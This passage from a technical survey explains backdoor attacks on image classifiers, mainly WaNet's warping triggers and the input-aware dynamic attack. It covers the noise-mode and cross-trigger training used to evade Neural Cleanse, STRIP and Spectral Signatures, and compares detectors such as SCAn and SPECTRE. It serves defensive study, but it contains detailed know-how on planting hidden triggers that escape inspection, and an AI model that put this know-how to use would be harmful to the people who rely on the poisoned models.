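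Nguyen and Tran conclude that the network had learned pixel-level artefacts of the warp rather than the warp itself. They don't say exactly what these artefacts are, but the resampling is a likely source. Averaging neighbouring pixels blurs fine detail, and a fixed field does so most strongly at the same places in every image. A network that responds to small local irregularities could classify all the warped training images correctly, and a few isolated dots might imitate those irregularities.

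Their remedy is a third kind of training image, which they call noise mode. The training program treats each image in one of three ways, chosen at random:

| Mode | Probability | Image | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.7 | unchanged | correct class |
| Attack | 0.1 | warped with M | target class |
| Noise | 0.2 | warped with M plus random displacements | correct class |

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so about 5,000 of them have the attacker's warp, M, and 10,000 have another warp. Most images with traces of resampling have their correct label, so a network that assigned all such images to the target class would usually be wrong. To fit the data, it has to distinguish M from the other warps.

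After this training, the patterns that Neural Cleanse reconstructed on CIFAR-10 looked similar to those from clean models. The anomaly index stayed below the threshold of 2 on all four datasets, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 it was lower than for the clean models. The patterns changed in the same way on MNIST and on German traffic signs, and for a second target class.

In their conference slides, Nguyen and Tran say noise mode is meant to guarantee that the warping field is unique, meaning that only M activates the backdoor. The noise-mode results don't fully support this claim. Noise mode adds a separate random displacement to M at each pixel, so its fields are rougher than M. A network could learn to ignore rough warps and still respond to many smooth ones. Applying a smooth warp generated from a new 4 by 4 grid to test images would settle the matter, but the noise-mode results do not cover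 that case.

### Success rates

Nguyen and Tran tested WaNet on four datasets. The table's last column gives accuracy on images with noise-mode warps, which the network should classify correctly.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) | Accuracy on other warps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.52 | 99.86 | 98.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.15 | 99.55 | 93.55 |
| German traffic signs | 98.97 | 98.78 | 98.01 |
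| CelebA (faces) | 78.99 | 99.33 | 76.74 |

With eight different random warping fields on CIFAR-10, the ASR averaged 99.40 percent and barely varied, so the results do not depend on a particular choice of field. But the warp must be strong enough, because when k or s is very small, the warped images are nearly identical to clean ones, and the network treats them as a minority of ordinary images with wrong labels.

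In a second version of the attack, the trigger makes the network classify each image as the next class on the list instead of as one target class. The ASR was 93.36 percent on CIFAR-10 and 78.58 percent on CelebA. The ASR was probably lower on CelebA because that model's clean accuracy was only 78.73 percent, and the network has to recognise the true class before it can output the next one.

The trigger also worked in photographs of the images. Nguyen and Tran displayed 50 clean and 50 warped images on a screen and photographed them with a phone. The network classified 98 percent of the clean photographs correctly and assigned 96 percent of the warped ones to the target class. The test was small, but the result is notable for a distortion of about a pixel.

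WaNet is less reliable on some newer models. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) presents a backdoor detector for the image-and-text model CLIP and includes WaNet as a test case, with the same three probabilities. WaNet's attack success rate ranged from 80 to 99 percent on the "seen" parts of nine datasets and from 44 to 98 percent on the "unseen" parts.

### What people notice

Nguyen and Tran also tested whether people could spot the triggered images, which the ISSBA paper did not do. They mixed 25 traffic sign images with a triggered version of each. Forty people, who had first learned how the attack works, judged whether each of the 50 images was genuine, giving 2,000 answers per attack. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers.

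| Attack | Triggered images (%) | Clean images (%) | All images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7 | 6.1 | 7.4 |
| Blended image | 1.4 | 10.1 | 5.7 |
| Stripes (SIG) | 2.7 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Reflections (ReFool) | 2.3 | 13.1 | 7.7 |
| WaNet | 38.6 | 17.4 | 28.0 |

People made far more mistakes with WaNet than with any earlier attack, where they misjudged at most 7.7 percent of the images, but still fewer than the 50 percent expected from guessing. They correctly identified 61.4 percent of the warped images and wrongly suspected only 17.4 percent of the clean ones, so they could often tell the difference. The word "imperceptible" in the paper's subtitle therefore overstates how well the warp was hidden from these participants.

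The viewers had an advantage, however, because they knew what to look for and the set contained both versions of every picture. A warp may also be unusually hard to hide in a traffic sign because everybody knows what shape signs should be. In the two examples that people detected most often, a circular sign was not quite round and another sign had a slightly curved edge. Somebody skimming a large collection of animal photographs without expecting a warp would probably notice far less.

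Later papers still use versions of this experiment. *BppAttack* (2022) repeated it with the same number of images and participants to compare its own trigger with WaNet and others. WaNet again fooled people more often than older attacks, but it left subtle artefacts that people could find. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026), 20 people had to pick the one poisoned image in each group of five, so random guessing would be wrong 80 percent of the time. Unlike in Nguyen and Tran's experiment, a person's tendency to answer "genuine" cannot affect the score.

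### The test for a spectral signature

Fine-Pruning and STRIP failed against WaNet too. As Nguyen and Tran pruned more neurons, clean accuracy was never far above the attack success rate, so a defender could not remove the backdoor without ruining the model. With STRIP, the triggered images had about the same entropy as clean ones. According to Nguyen and Tran, this is because STRIP's blending destroys the warp.

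None of these tests directly compares the activations of clean and triggered images. Nguyen and Tran left out defences that search the training data because the victim in their scenario never sees that data. In an appendix, however, they checked whether WaNet leaves a spectral signature. For 5,000 clean and 1,172 warped CIFAR-10 images, they plotted how strongly each image's representation correlated with the top singular vector. The two histograms overlapped so much that Nguyen and Tran call them "completely inseparable".

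A shortage of poison does not explain the failure. Warped images made up 19 percent of the sample, compared with 9 percent in the plot by Tran and colleagues that the experiment repeats. A shift of length Δ adds 0.154Δ² to the variance at 19 percent and only 0.083Δ² at 9 percent, so the same shift should have been easier to find here. The poison was also a clear minority, which rules out the reversal of scores that may have affected the ISSBA test. However, the paper does not state which classes the clean images came from. If they came from all ten, differences between the classes could have determined the top direction. The number 5,000 suggests a single class, because each CIFAR-10 class has that many training images.

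Nguyen and Tran suggest that a few dominant backdoor neurons cause the spectral signature in older attacks, and that WaNet has no such neurons. They cite the Fine-Pruning results as proof. But as with ISSBA, those results don't rule out a few dominant neurons, because a backdoor that depends on them can survive Fine-Pruning if clean images also activate them. Wang and colleagues' 2022 work on feature-space triggers found that triggered images, including WaNet's, produce similar levels of activity in the 3 percent of neurons most important to the backdoor.

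There is also a mathematical problem with the explanation. A spectral signature does not require a small number of neurons. If a trigger raises one neuron's activation by 6, the representation moves by a distance of 6. If it raises 64 neurons by 0.75 each, the distance is

√(64 × 0.75²) = 6

Both shifts add the same variance, each along its own direction. The top singular vector can point in any direction, including one that combines all 64 neurons equally. Whether it reveals the poison depends on how large and consistent the shift is, and on how much clean images vary in other directions.

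That last factor can hide even a clear separation. In an invented example, the representations have only two dimensions. Clean images vary a lot horizontally, with a standard deviation of 10, and little vertically, with a standard deviation of 1. The trigger moves images up by 5, and 19 percent of the images are poisoned. The total variance is then

horizontal: 10² = 100

vertical: 1² + 0.154 × 5² ≈ 4.8

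The two groups overlap completely along the top singular vector, which is horizontal. Yet a horizontal line halfway between the groups would leave fewer than 1 percent of the images on the wrong side. The trigger would have to move the images by more than 25 before the top singular vector became vertical.

Tran and colleagues' data contain a real example of this. When they projected their representations onto a random direction, clean and poisoned images were hard to tell apart, and the lengths of the vectors also overlapped substantially. Projecting onto the top singular vector separated the same images clearly, so overlap in one projection is weak evidence of overlap in others.

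The WaNet test shows that Spectral Signatures would not have removed the warped images from this sample, but the activations of clean and warped images may still differ. The warp may shift activations only slightly, by a larger amount that natural variation hides, or in different directions for different images, and a single histogram cannot distinguish these cases.

Comparing the singular values with and without poison would narrow them down. Tran and colleagues did this for their patches and found that adding poisoned pictures of cars to the class "cat" raised the top singular value from 1,017 to 1,884, a sign that the trigger had created a new main direction. Nguyen and Tran report no such comparison. A researcher who knows which images are poisoned could also train a linear classifier on some of the representations and test it on the rest, which would search all directions at once for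 a consistent difference.

### A training-control attack and a claim from 2021

These results apply to a training-control attack. Noise mode uses that control heavily, since the noise and attack modes together warp 30 percent of the training images. A poison-only attacker could rarely alter so many.

The trigger is much weaker without that control. *SoK* (2023), a systematic comparison of triggers, reports that WaNet needs more poisoned data than BadNets and reached an ASR of at most 59 percent in its tests. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi, Xie and colleagues, 2022) shows that clean and poisoned images form visibly separate groups in latent space under a poison-only version of WaNet. The overlap in Nguyen and Tran's histograms is therefore not a general property of warps and may be partly due to their training procedure.

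Nguyen and Tran's 2021 claim that WaNet passes "all the known defense methods" is broader than the tests they report. They tested it against Neural Cleanse, Fine-Pruning, STRIP and Spectral Signatures, and with a visualisation tool that highlights the image regions behind a prediction. They report no result for ABS, a 2019 method that scans a network for suspicious neurons and reconstructs triggers from them, although they mention it in their overview of existing defences. Wang and colleagues later ran ABS on ten WaNet models and ten clean models for MNIST. It caught seven of the WaNet models and wrongly flagged two clean ones. Their own method, which reconstructs triggers in feature space, caught nine and wrongly flagged one.

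## A new pattern for every image: the input-aware attack

*Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (Nguyen and Tran, NeurIPS 2020) describes an attack in which a neural network generates a pattern from each image, and the classifier learns to respond to a pattern only on the image it was made for. The attack predates WaNet. WaNet and ISSBA also change the pixels of each image differently, but neither trains the classifier to reject a pattern made for another image.

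The patterns are visible, and Nguyen and Tran concede that they look unnatural. If a detector misses this attack, the faintness of the trigger can't be the reason, so the attack shows the effect of making triggers sample-specific without also making them invisible.

### Earlier dynamic backdoors

Salem, Wen and colleagues (2020) had already varied the trigger in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, with three attacks that place a small square at changing positions in the picture. Random Backdoor fills the square with random pixel values. The Backdoor Generating Network (BaN) computes the square from random numbers and trains together with the classifier. The third, c-BaN, also takes the target class as an input, so the attacker can choose any class without reserving a part of the picture for it. All three had an ASR of about 100 percent, and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10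 was within half a percentage point of a clean model's 92.4 percent.

These attacks generate the square without using the image, so any square works on any image. BaN's squares for handwritten digits looked nearly alike until Salem and colleagues added more randomness to the network. *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) does not count such triggers as sample-specific, because its definition requires the trigger to depend on the image.

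Reusable triggers have practical advantages. An attacker can print a square and stick it on an object, or try several squares on one picture until one works. The attacker also does not need to control training. On MNIST, Salem and colleagues reached an ASR of 100 percent by poisoning the data with squares from generators they had trained on CIFAR-10.

Neural Cleanse classified all the backdoored models as clean. But each had a backdoor for every class, so no single mask would stand out as unusually small. The result therefore doesn't show that varying the pattern is enough to defeat Neural Cleanse.

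### Two conditions and how training enforces them

The input-aware attack adds its trigger with the same mask-and-pattern formula that Neural Cleanse uses in its search, but two small networks compute the mask and the pattern from each image. The attacker trains the mask network first and freezes it, then trains the pattern network together with the classifier for about 600 passes through the data.

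Write g(x) for the trigger generated from x, B(x, t) for the image x with trigger t added, and f for the classifier. Nguyen and Tran set two conditions for every pair of different images xᵢ and xⱼ. The first, diversity, requires some fixed ε above zero such that

‖g(xᵢ) − g(xⱼ)‖ / ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ > ε

Under ISSBA's definition, two patterns that differ in one pixel are different enough. Here, the more two images differ, the more their patterns must differ. The second condition, non-reusability, says that a trigger made for xᵢ leaves xⱼ with its correct label yⱼ:

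f(B(xⱼ, g(xᵢ))) = yⱼ

A diversity loss encourages the first condition during training. For two images x and x′, it is

‖x − x′‖ / ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖

If the images are 10 apart, the loss is 2 when their patterns are 5 apart and 100 when their patterns are only 0.1 apart.

The cross-trigger rule enforces the second condition. The training program treats each image in one of three ways, chosen at random:

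| Mode | Probability | Image | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.8 | unchanged | correct class |
| Attack | 0.1 | with its own pattern | target class |
| Cross-trigger | 0.1 | with another image's pattern | correct class |

WaNet's noise mode later applied the same idea to warps.

### Results, and what happens without each condition

Nguyen and Tran tested the attack on images that neither network had seen in training. Cross-trigger accuracy is the share of images that keep their correct label when they carry another image's pattern.

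| Dataset | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) | Cross-trigger accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.54 | 99.54 | 95.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.65 | 99.32 | 88.16 |
| German traffic signs | 99.27 | 99.84 | 96.80 |

The patterns are not perfectly exclusive to their own images. On CIFAR-10, the classifier mislabelled 11.84 percent of images with a borrowed pattern and 5.35 percent of clean images. Even if all those errors went to the target class, a borrowed pattern would activate the backdoor on fewer than 12 percent of images, about half the rate of ISSBA's mismatched noise on ImageNet. Using the cross-trigger mode more often raised cross-trigger accuracy to as much as 93 percent.

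When Nguyen and Tran dropped the cross-trigger rule but kept the diversity loss, cross-trigger accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 10 percent, the expected result if the model assigns every image to the target class, since a tenth of the images belong there. Neural Cleanse then flagged the model with an anomaly index of 9.43, far above its threshold. The diversity loss was still pushing the patterns apart, so using different pixels for each image was not enough to hide this backdoor. The attack evaded Neural Cleanse because the cross-trigger rule kept a pattern made for one image from working on others.

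Dropping only the diversity loss made training fail. The generator produced the same pattern for every image, so the attack and cross-trigger modes assigned different labels to the same input, and accuracy stayed at 10 percent in all three tests.

### Why Neural Cleanse and STRIP fail

A toy version of the attack illustrates the reasons. Suppose the generator measures a picture's average brightness and writes that number into one corner pixel, and the classifier outputs the target class when the two numbers match. A corner value of 120 then triggers the backdoor in a picture with an average brightness of 120, but not in one with an average of 80, where the corner value must be 80.

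Neural Cleanse needs one small pattern that works on every picture, but no single corner value works for all of them. A pattern that replaced most of the picture could set both the average and the corner value, but its mask would be large, and clean classes also have large masks. Nguyen and Tran give essentially the same explanation for their result.

STRIP's blending breaks the match between pattern and image. Suppose STRIP blends the first picture half and half with one that has an average brightness of 200 and a corner value of 30. The new average is 160, but the new corner value is 75, so the corner no longer matches the average. As a result, the network's predictions for Nguyen and Tran's triggered images varied after blending, much like those for clean images.

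Strong blurring reduced accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images from 94.65 to 35.24 percent, but the ASR stayed at 99.67 percent. This suggests that the classifier matches triggers to images by coarse features rather than exact pixel values. However, the classifier might also assign some blurred images to the target class without any trigger, and Nguyen and Tran do not report how often that happens.

### A shared feature behind different patterns

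In the toy version, the corner value changes from image to image, but the difference between the corner and the average is always zero. A neuron that computed this difference would have the same activation for every triggered image. So although the argument against Neural Cleanse rules out a small universal pattern in the pixels, there could still be a universal feature inside the network.

Some similarity among triggered images is unavoidable. The last layer of a typical classifier scores each class k with a weighted sum of the latent representation h, using weights wₖ and a constant bₖ. For the target class c to win, every other class k must satisfy

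(w_c − wₖ)·h + b_c − bₖ > 0

All successfully triggered images meet these conditions, however different their patterns, but so do clean images of the target class. The inequalities therefore guarantee that triggered images resemble the target class in the directions that decide the output. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures need triggered images to differ from clean images of that class, which the inequalities do not guarantee.

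Experiments do point to a feature that the triggered images share. Wang and colleagues found in 2022 that the input-aware attack's triggered images, like WaNet's, produce similar activity in the neurons that matter most to the backdoor. *UNIT* (2024) compared 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images on the most important 1 percent of neurons in one layer, and found a large shift for a range of attacks, including this one. Both studies used triggered images to choose the neurons, which favours neurons that respond to the trigger. A defender without such images can't choose them that way.

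*Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) offers evidence that does not depend on such a choice. The experimenters made small changes to neurons' weights, selected to cause as many errors as possible. In a clean CIFAR-10 model, the errors favoured a class that nobody had targeted. In a BadNets model and an input-aware model, most errors were predictions of the target class. The input-aware network therefore has an internal route to the target class that small changes to its neurons can activate.

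A more direct test would hold the supposed backdoor neurons at their triggered values and replace all the other activations. *UNICORN* (2023) did this for a patch backdoor, taking the replacements from 100 random clean images, and the network still output the target class 95.32 percent of the time. The same experiment on an input-aware model would show whether the signal that the pattern matches the image is separate from the image's other features.

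Searching for the shared feature also detects backdoored models that searching for a pixel pattern misses. Wang and colleagues ran four existing reconstruction tools on 20 CIFAR-10 models with input-aware backdoors and 20 clean ones. The tools classified 50 to 58 percent of the models correctly, little or no better than guessing, while a search that included feature space classified 95 percent correctly.

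### Backdoor patterns and adversarial perturbations

Nguyen and Tran argue that their triggers are hard to distinguish from adversarial perturbations, which fool ordinary models too. Several early defences find a candidate trigger and check it by adding it to other clean images. An input-aware trigger fails this check, as an adversarial perturbation usually does, so the defender may dismiss it as one.

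An ordinary adversarial attack exploits weaknesses the model already has and leaves its weights alone, whereas the input-aware attack trains the classifier to respond to the generator's patterns. A defender with a triggered image and a separately trained clean model could test for this by running the image through the clean model, which should not assign it to the target class. The input-aware attack also differs in needing no new search for each image. Once trained, the generator produces a pattern in about 1.4 milliseconds.

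Backdoors and adversarial examples can still interact inside a backdoored network. *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2022) generated adversarial examples on backdoored models without specifying which wrong class they should reach. The models tended to classify them as the backdoor's target class, and their features resembled those of triggered images. *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (2024) also found that the features of these adversarial examples were much closer to those of triggered images than to those of adversarial examples from a clean model. Attacking a single image may therefore activate a feature that the network learned from backdoor training, even when the perturbation looks nothing like the trigger.

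### How far the backdoor task is from the main task

In *Understanding Impacts of Task Similarity on Backdoor Attack and Detection*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2022) measure how much a backdoored model's task differs from a clean model's. They describe each task as a probability distribution over pairs of an image and a label. The backdoor task adds triggered images with the target label. The backdoor distance measures how well the best possible test could distinguish the two distributions. They normalise it to compare attacks on a scale where 0 means identical tasks and values near 1 mean almost no overlap on triggered images.

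Three quantities control the distance:

- β reflects how much poison the attacker uses.
- κ is the probability of the original images in ordinary data divided by the probability of their triggered versions. It is large when triggered images look unlike anything in the data.
- S, between 0 and 1, measures how differently the clean and backdoored models label triggered images.

Leaving out a factor close to 1, Tang and colleagues' result puts the normalised distance between

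1 − (1 − S)/(βκ) and 1

The tasks can therefore be similar only if the triggered images are plausible as ordinary data (small κ) and a clean model already tends to predict the label the attacker wants (small S). Building the trigger from ordinary features is not enough. One attack in the comparison blends two ordinary pictures, so all its features come from the main task, but the blends are so improbable as photographs that the distance is still 1.00.

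For the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10, Tang and colleagues estimated κ at about 45,000 and the distance at 1.00. With β = 0.1, the formula gives a distance above 0.999 whatever the outputs are. κ is large partly because the trigger is large, since it must contain enough information for the classifier to determine whether it matches the image. Its average length as a vector of pixel changes was 5.96, compared with 2.37 for BadNets. The relation between trigger and image was also harder to learn from few examples. When the number of poisoned images fell from 500 to 25, the ASR dropped from 98.1 to 20.1 percent, while the ASR for BadNets dropped from almost 100 to 38.9 percent.

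The estimates of κ are rough because they rely on a generative model and random sampling. For an attack that hides its latent features, the reported κ of about 55 implies a distance of at least 0.8, but the reported distance is 0.67, so at least one of these figures must be wrong. The input-aware result is less sensitive to errors in κ, which would have to be about 450 times smaller for the distance to be as low as 0.9.

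Tang and colleagues predict that a backdoor with a small distance is hard to detect. They tested this with 200 clean and 200 backdoored models per attack on each of four datasets. The table gives the range of detection accuracy across the datasets, and guessing would score 50 percent.

| Detector | What it examines | BadNets (%) | Input-aware (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNTD | outputs on specially chosen inputs | 97.8–100 | 97.3–99.5 |
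| K-ARM | reconstructed triggers | 95.5–100 | 75.0–80.8 |
| SCAn | activations | 94.3–100 | 67.8–74.8 |
| Activation Clustering | activations | 91.8–98.5 | 59.8–66.5 |
| ABS | single influential neurons | 94.8–100 | 54.8–59.0 |
| TND | similarity of perturbations | 94.5–100 | 49.8–53.0 |

Across six attacks and four datasets, the distance had a correlation of 0.98 with the accuracy of the best detector. However, most of the values fall into three groups, so the correlation is based on less variety than 24 distinct combinations would provide. The best detector for the input-aware attack was MNTD, which learns from many clean and backdoored example models. An attacker may be able to train against MNTD. Salem and colleagues did so with c-BaN, and the share of MNTD classifiers that flagged the model fell from 98 to 2 percent.

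K-ARM, an improved relative of Neural Cleanse, did much better in Tang and colleagues' experiment than in Wang and colleagues', where it detected only 2 of 20 input-aware models. The source classes could explain the difference. Tang and colleagues' backdoors worked on images from a single class, and a fixed pattern that fools the model on one class may be easier to find than one that works on all of them.

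The large distance does not guarantee that activation-based tests will detect the attack. For these tests, Tang and colleagues prove only an upper limit on how strongly the average activations of two groups can differ. A small distance lowers that limit, but the difference can be small even when the distance is large. The input-aware attack and BadNets have nearly the same distance, yet Activation Clustering classified 98 percent of the CIFAR-10 models correctly for BadNets and only 65.8 percent for the input-aware attack.

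## A 2023 comparison of latent separation across attacks

Most of the experiments so far tested one attack under conditions its inventors chose, which makes the results hard to compare. In a paper at the 2023 machine learning conference ICLR, Qi and colleagues ran ISSBA, the input-aware attack and several fixed triggers in the same poison-only setting and applied four activation-based detectors to each: Spectral Signatures, Activation Clustering, SCAn and SPECTRE. The last two take into account how much clean images vary in each direction, so they can find a shift that larger natural variation would otherwise hide.

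### One setting for all attacks

Qi and colleagues poisoned 150 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 and labelled them as the target class. That class has about 5,000 clean images, so roughly 2.9 percent of the images with its label were poisoned. They then trained ResNet-20, a small classifier whose latent representation has 64 numbers, from scratch in the usual way. The worked example on Spectral Signatures at the start used the same sizes, and there the method needed a common shift of about 2 standard deviations to work at all. The results average three networks trained with different random seeds.

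Two choices favoured the detectors. Qi and colleagues trained networks both with and without data augmentation (random flips and crops of the training images) and reported whichever gave the better defence result, because augmentation can change the outcome a lot and a defender does not know in advance whether to use it. They also set Spectral Signatures and SPECTRE to remove 1.5 times the true amount of poison, although a real defender would have to guess that amount.

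### SCAn: the same variation in every class

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, introduced the statistical contamination analyser, or SCAn. It treats an image's latent representation r as the sum of two parts:

r = μ + e

Here μ is the mean of the image's class, and e is the variation from one image to the next, such as pose or lighting. Tang and colleagues assume that this variation has the same covariance in every class, so its size in any given direction doesn't depend on the class. Their example is face recognition, where a smile changes one person's picture in much the same way as another's.

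If the assumption holds, the defender can measure normal variation on a small set of clean images from all classes and use it to judge each class separately:

1. Estimate the shared covariance from the clean images.
2. Split the images of one class into two groups at random and compute the mean of each group.
3. Find the boundary that best separates the two means, given the shared covariance, and reassign each image according to its side of the boundary. Recompute the means and repeat until the groups stop changing.
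4. Calculate how much better two means fit the class than one.

The last step uses a likelihood-ratio statistic:

J = Σ [d²(r, μ) − d²(r, μⱼ)]

The sum runs over all images in the class, μⱼ is the mean of the image's group, and d² is the squared distance after scaling by the shared covariance. SCAn then compares J across classes using the median absolute deviation, as Neural Cleanse does with mask sizes. An unusually high value means the class probably contains two populations.

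Even a clean class gets a positive J, because two means always fit better than one. In a simplified calculation, cutting a normally distributed class through the middle reduces the squared distances by about 0.64 per image. If a fraction ε of the class is poison and the trigger shifts it by Δ standard deviations, separating the poison reduces them by ε(1 − ε)Δ². With 150 poisoned and 5,000 clean images, separating the poison gives the larger reduction only when Δ is above about 4.7. With 300 poisoned images, about 3.5 is enough. SCAn can therefore miss a class completely at one level of poisoning and catch it at a slightly higher one.

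Tang and colleagues found that clean images amounting to 0.3 percent of the dataset were enough to estimate the covariance. Their method still assumes that clean and poisoned images have different means but the same covariance, which *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* identifies as the assumption behind linear discriminant analysis.

### SPECTRE: rescaling before scoring

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, attribute the failures of Spectral Signatures to the direction it examines. It uses the top singular vector, the direction in which clean images vary most, but poisoned images often differ from clean ones in a direction where clean images vary little.

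Their remedy is whitening, which rescales the representations so that clean images vary equally in all directions. In the invented WaNet example, clean images varied ten times as much horizontally as vertically, so the top singular vector did not reveal a trigger that moved images upwards. Dividing the horizontal coordinates by 10 leaves a variance of 1 horizontally and about 4.8 vertically, so the top singular vector now points towards the poisoned images.

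The defender doesn't know which images are clean, however, and has to estimate their covariance from a mixture of clean and poisoned images. Computing it from all the images would give a vertical variance of 4.8, and dividing by that would reduce the vertical variance to 1 and hide the poison again. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) argues more generally that ordinary whitening makes all directions equivalent, so the top one is effectively random. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, which a small share of outliers cannot distort much.

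Hayase and colleagues tested SPECTRE with and without whitening on a one-pixel trigger with 125 poisoned images. It found none of the poisoned images without whitening, 51 with ordinary whitening and 124 with robust whitening. Ordinary whitening probably still helped because SPECTRE does not rely on the top direction alone.

The complete method has three steps. It first reduces the representations to a smaller number of directions, at most about a hundred in the experiments, because a robust covariance estimate needs far more images than a class contains if there are thousands of dimensions. It then whitens the data. Finally, it gives each whitened vector h a quantum entropy (QUE) score:

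score = hᵀQh / trace(Q), where Q = exp(α(Σ − I)/(‖Σ‖ − 1))

Σ is the covariance of all the whitened vectors, I is the identity matrix and ‖Σ‖ is the largest variance in any direction. α determines how heavily the score weights directions with extra variance. At α = 0 every direction counts equally, and the score is the squared length of the vector divided by the number of dimensions. As α grows, the score depends increasingly on the direction with the largest variance, and in the limit it depends only on that direction.

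Hayase and colleagues use α = 4, a compromise that works for both concentrated and scattered signatures. In a test with 500 poisoned images, using the top direction alone left 118 of them in the data, using squared length left 3, and using α = 4 left none. In a weaker attack with 62 poisoned images, squared length left 22, while the top direction and α = 4 each left 5.

SPECTRE also has to identify the class the attacker targeted. It scores every class and cleans only the one with the highest average score. This choice was correct in all of Hayase and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments with an ASR above 33 percent. If the choice is wrong, SPECTRE removes no poisoned samples.

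### The silhouette score

Qi and colleagues also measured separation directly. For each image in the target class, let a be its average distance to the other images in its own group (clean or poisoned) and b its average distance to the images in the other group. The image's silhouette score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

If a is 6 and b is 10, the score is 0.4. If the two distances are equal, it is 0. The score for an attack is the average over the images.

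Activation Clustering uses the same formula on clusters that it finds itself. Qi and colleagues knew which images were poisoned and used the true groups, so a defender could not compute their version. Their version is also an imperfect measure of how detectable an attack is, because about 97 percent of the images in the class are clean and dominate the average. Unless the distances are rescaled first, the directions in which clean images vary most also dominate the result, the weakness SPECTRE was designed to fix.

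### What the four detectors removed

The table gives each attack's silhouette score and the share of its poisoned images that each detector removed.

| Attack | Silhouette score | Spectral Signatures (%) | Activation Clustering (%) | SCAn (%) | SPECTRE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISSBA | 0.39 | 63.5 | 0 | 91.8 | 100 |
| Input-aware | 0.44 | 87.8 | 30.6 | 62.9 | 99.8 |
| BadNets | 0.47 | 98.0 | 100 | 99.1 | 100 |
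| Blended image | 0.26 | 53.8 | 0 | 0 | 96.4 |

Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering were less effective against ISSBA and the input-aware attack, which both use sample-specific triggers, than against BadNets. SPECTRE removed at least 99.8 percent of the poisoned images from both attacks, about the same share as for BadNets. Both attacks therefore left a latent signature in these networks, but not always where the simpler methods check for one.

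The fixed blended trigger from 2017 separated least. It had the lowest silhouette score, and no attack in the table had a smaller share of its images removed by any detector. Mixing one pattern faintly into the whole picture evidently weakened the signature more than varying the pattern from image to image. Part of the reason may be that the blended attack was also the weakest backdoor, with an ASR of 89.0 percent, compared with 95.3 percent or more for the others. Tran and colleagues had already found that weaker backdoors leave weaker signatures. But backdoor strength cannot be the whole explanation, because another attack, whose trigger works only on images from one class, had an ASR of 96.5 percent and a silhouette score of only 0.29.

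The ISSBA result also helps explain why Spectral Signatures gave the high scores to clean images when Li and colleagues originally tested it on ISSBA, possibly because poison made up most of the target class. In the 2023 comparison, poison was a small minority, as Spectral Signatures requires, and the method removed nearly two thirds of the poisoned images.

The detectors also differ in how many clean images they remove. Spectral Signatures removed 4.2 to 4.4 percent of the clean images in these four tests. It removes 225 images from each of the ten classes, or 2,250 in total, although only 150 are poisoned. SPECTRE removes 225 images from one class, and it removed 0.2 percent of the clean images.

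Some of the averages probably combine very uneven results. Activation Clustering and SCAn first test whether a class is suspicious, and they remove nothing from classes they don't flag. Activation Clustering's average of 30.6 percent over three networks could therefore mean that it caught nearly all the poison in one and none in the other two. With so few networks, a different outcome on one of them would change the average by about 30 points.

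The elimination rate also does not reliably predict whether the backdoor survives. Spectral Signatures left about 55 of ISSBA's poisoned images, and a network retrained on the remaining data had an ASR of 1.1 percent. It left about 18 of the input-aware attack's images on average, yet the ASR after retraining was 72.4 percent. One run in which the detector missed many images could have raised that average, but Qi and colleagues do not report the runs separately.

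### More poison, and traffic signs

Qi and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 test with 300 poisoned images. Most detectors performed better with more poison. SCAn's elimination rate for the blended attack rose from 0 to 94.7 percent, and Activation Clustering's for the input-aware attack rose from 30.6 to 95.7 percent. SPECTRE still removed at least 98.7 percent of the poison for all four attacks.

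Spectral Signatures got worse on the sample-specific triggers. It removed only 19.3 percent of ISSBA's images, down from 63.5 percent, and 72.3 percent of the input-aware attack's, down from 87.8 percent. This is surprising, because twice as much poison with the same shift adds nearly twice as much variance. Either the networks learned a smaller shift or one in a less prominent direction, or the results vary a lot between training runs. SCAn and SPECTRE removed 97.0 and 99.7 percent of ISSBA's images, so the attack still had a clear signature. The 63.5 percent in the main table should therefore not be treated as a stable property of the attack.

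The ranking reversed on the German traffic sign dataset. For the input-aware attack, with 0.3 percent of the training set poisoned, Spectral Signatures removed 96.2 percent of the poisoned images and SPECTRE removed none. But Spectral Signatures also removed 17.8 percent of the clean images, because it removes a fixed number from each of the dataset's 43 classes. SCAn offered a better balance, removing 84.8 percent of the poisoned images and 3.2 percent of the clean ones.

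SPECTRE may have removed none of the input-aware attack's poisoned images because it cleaned the wrong class. That mistake would produce all-or-nothing results, and SPECTRE also removed none of the blended attack's poisoned images but all of BadNets'. However, removing its full quota from a clean class would have given a sacrifice rate of about 0.45 percent, and Qi and colleagues report 0.1 percent. Whatever the cause, SPECTRE's failure does not show that the input-aware trigger left no signature, because two other activation-based detectors found most of the poisoned images.

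### A second comparison on a larger network

Several of the same researchers ran a similar comparison for *Towards A Proactive ML Approach for Detecting Backdoor Poison Samples* (2022). They used ResNet-18, which has about 40 times as many parameters as ResNet-20, and included the WaNet attack. The table gives the CIFAR-10 results, with elimination rate first and sacrifice rate second.

| Attack | Spectral Signatures (%) | Activation Clustering (%) | SCAn (%) | SPECTRE (%) |
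|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISSBA | 94.7 / 28.7 | 93.1 / 3.1 | 92.4 / 0 | 92.8 / 9.3 |
| Input-aware | 68.0 / 4.3 | 0 / 4.8 | 96.0 / 0 | 100 / 2.0 |
| WaNet | 87.2 / 48.0 | 94.8 / 3.8 | 87.7 / 0 | 88.7 / 22.7 |

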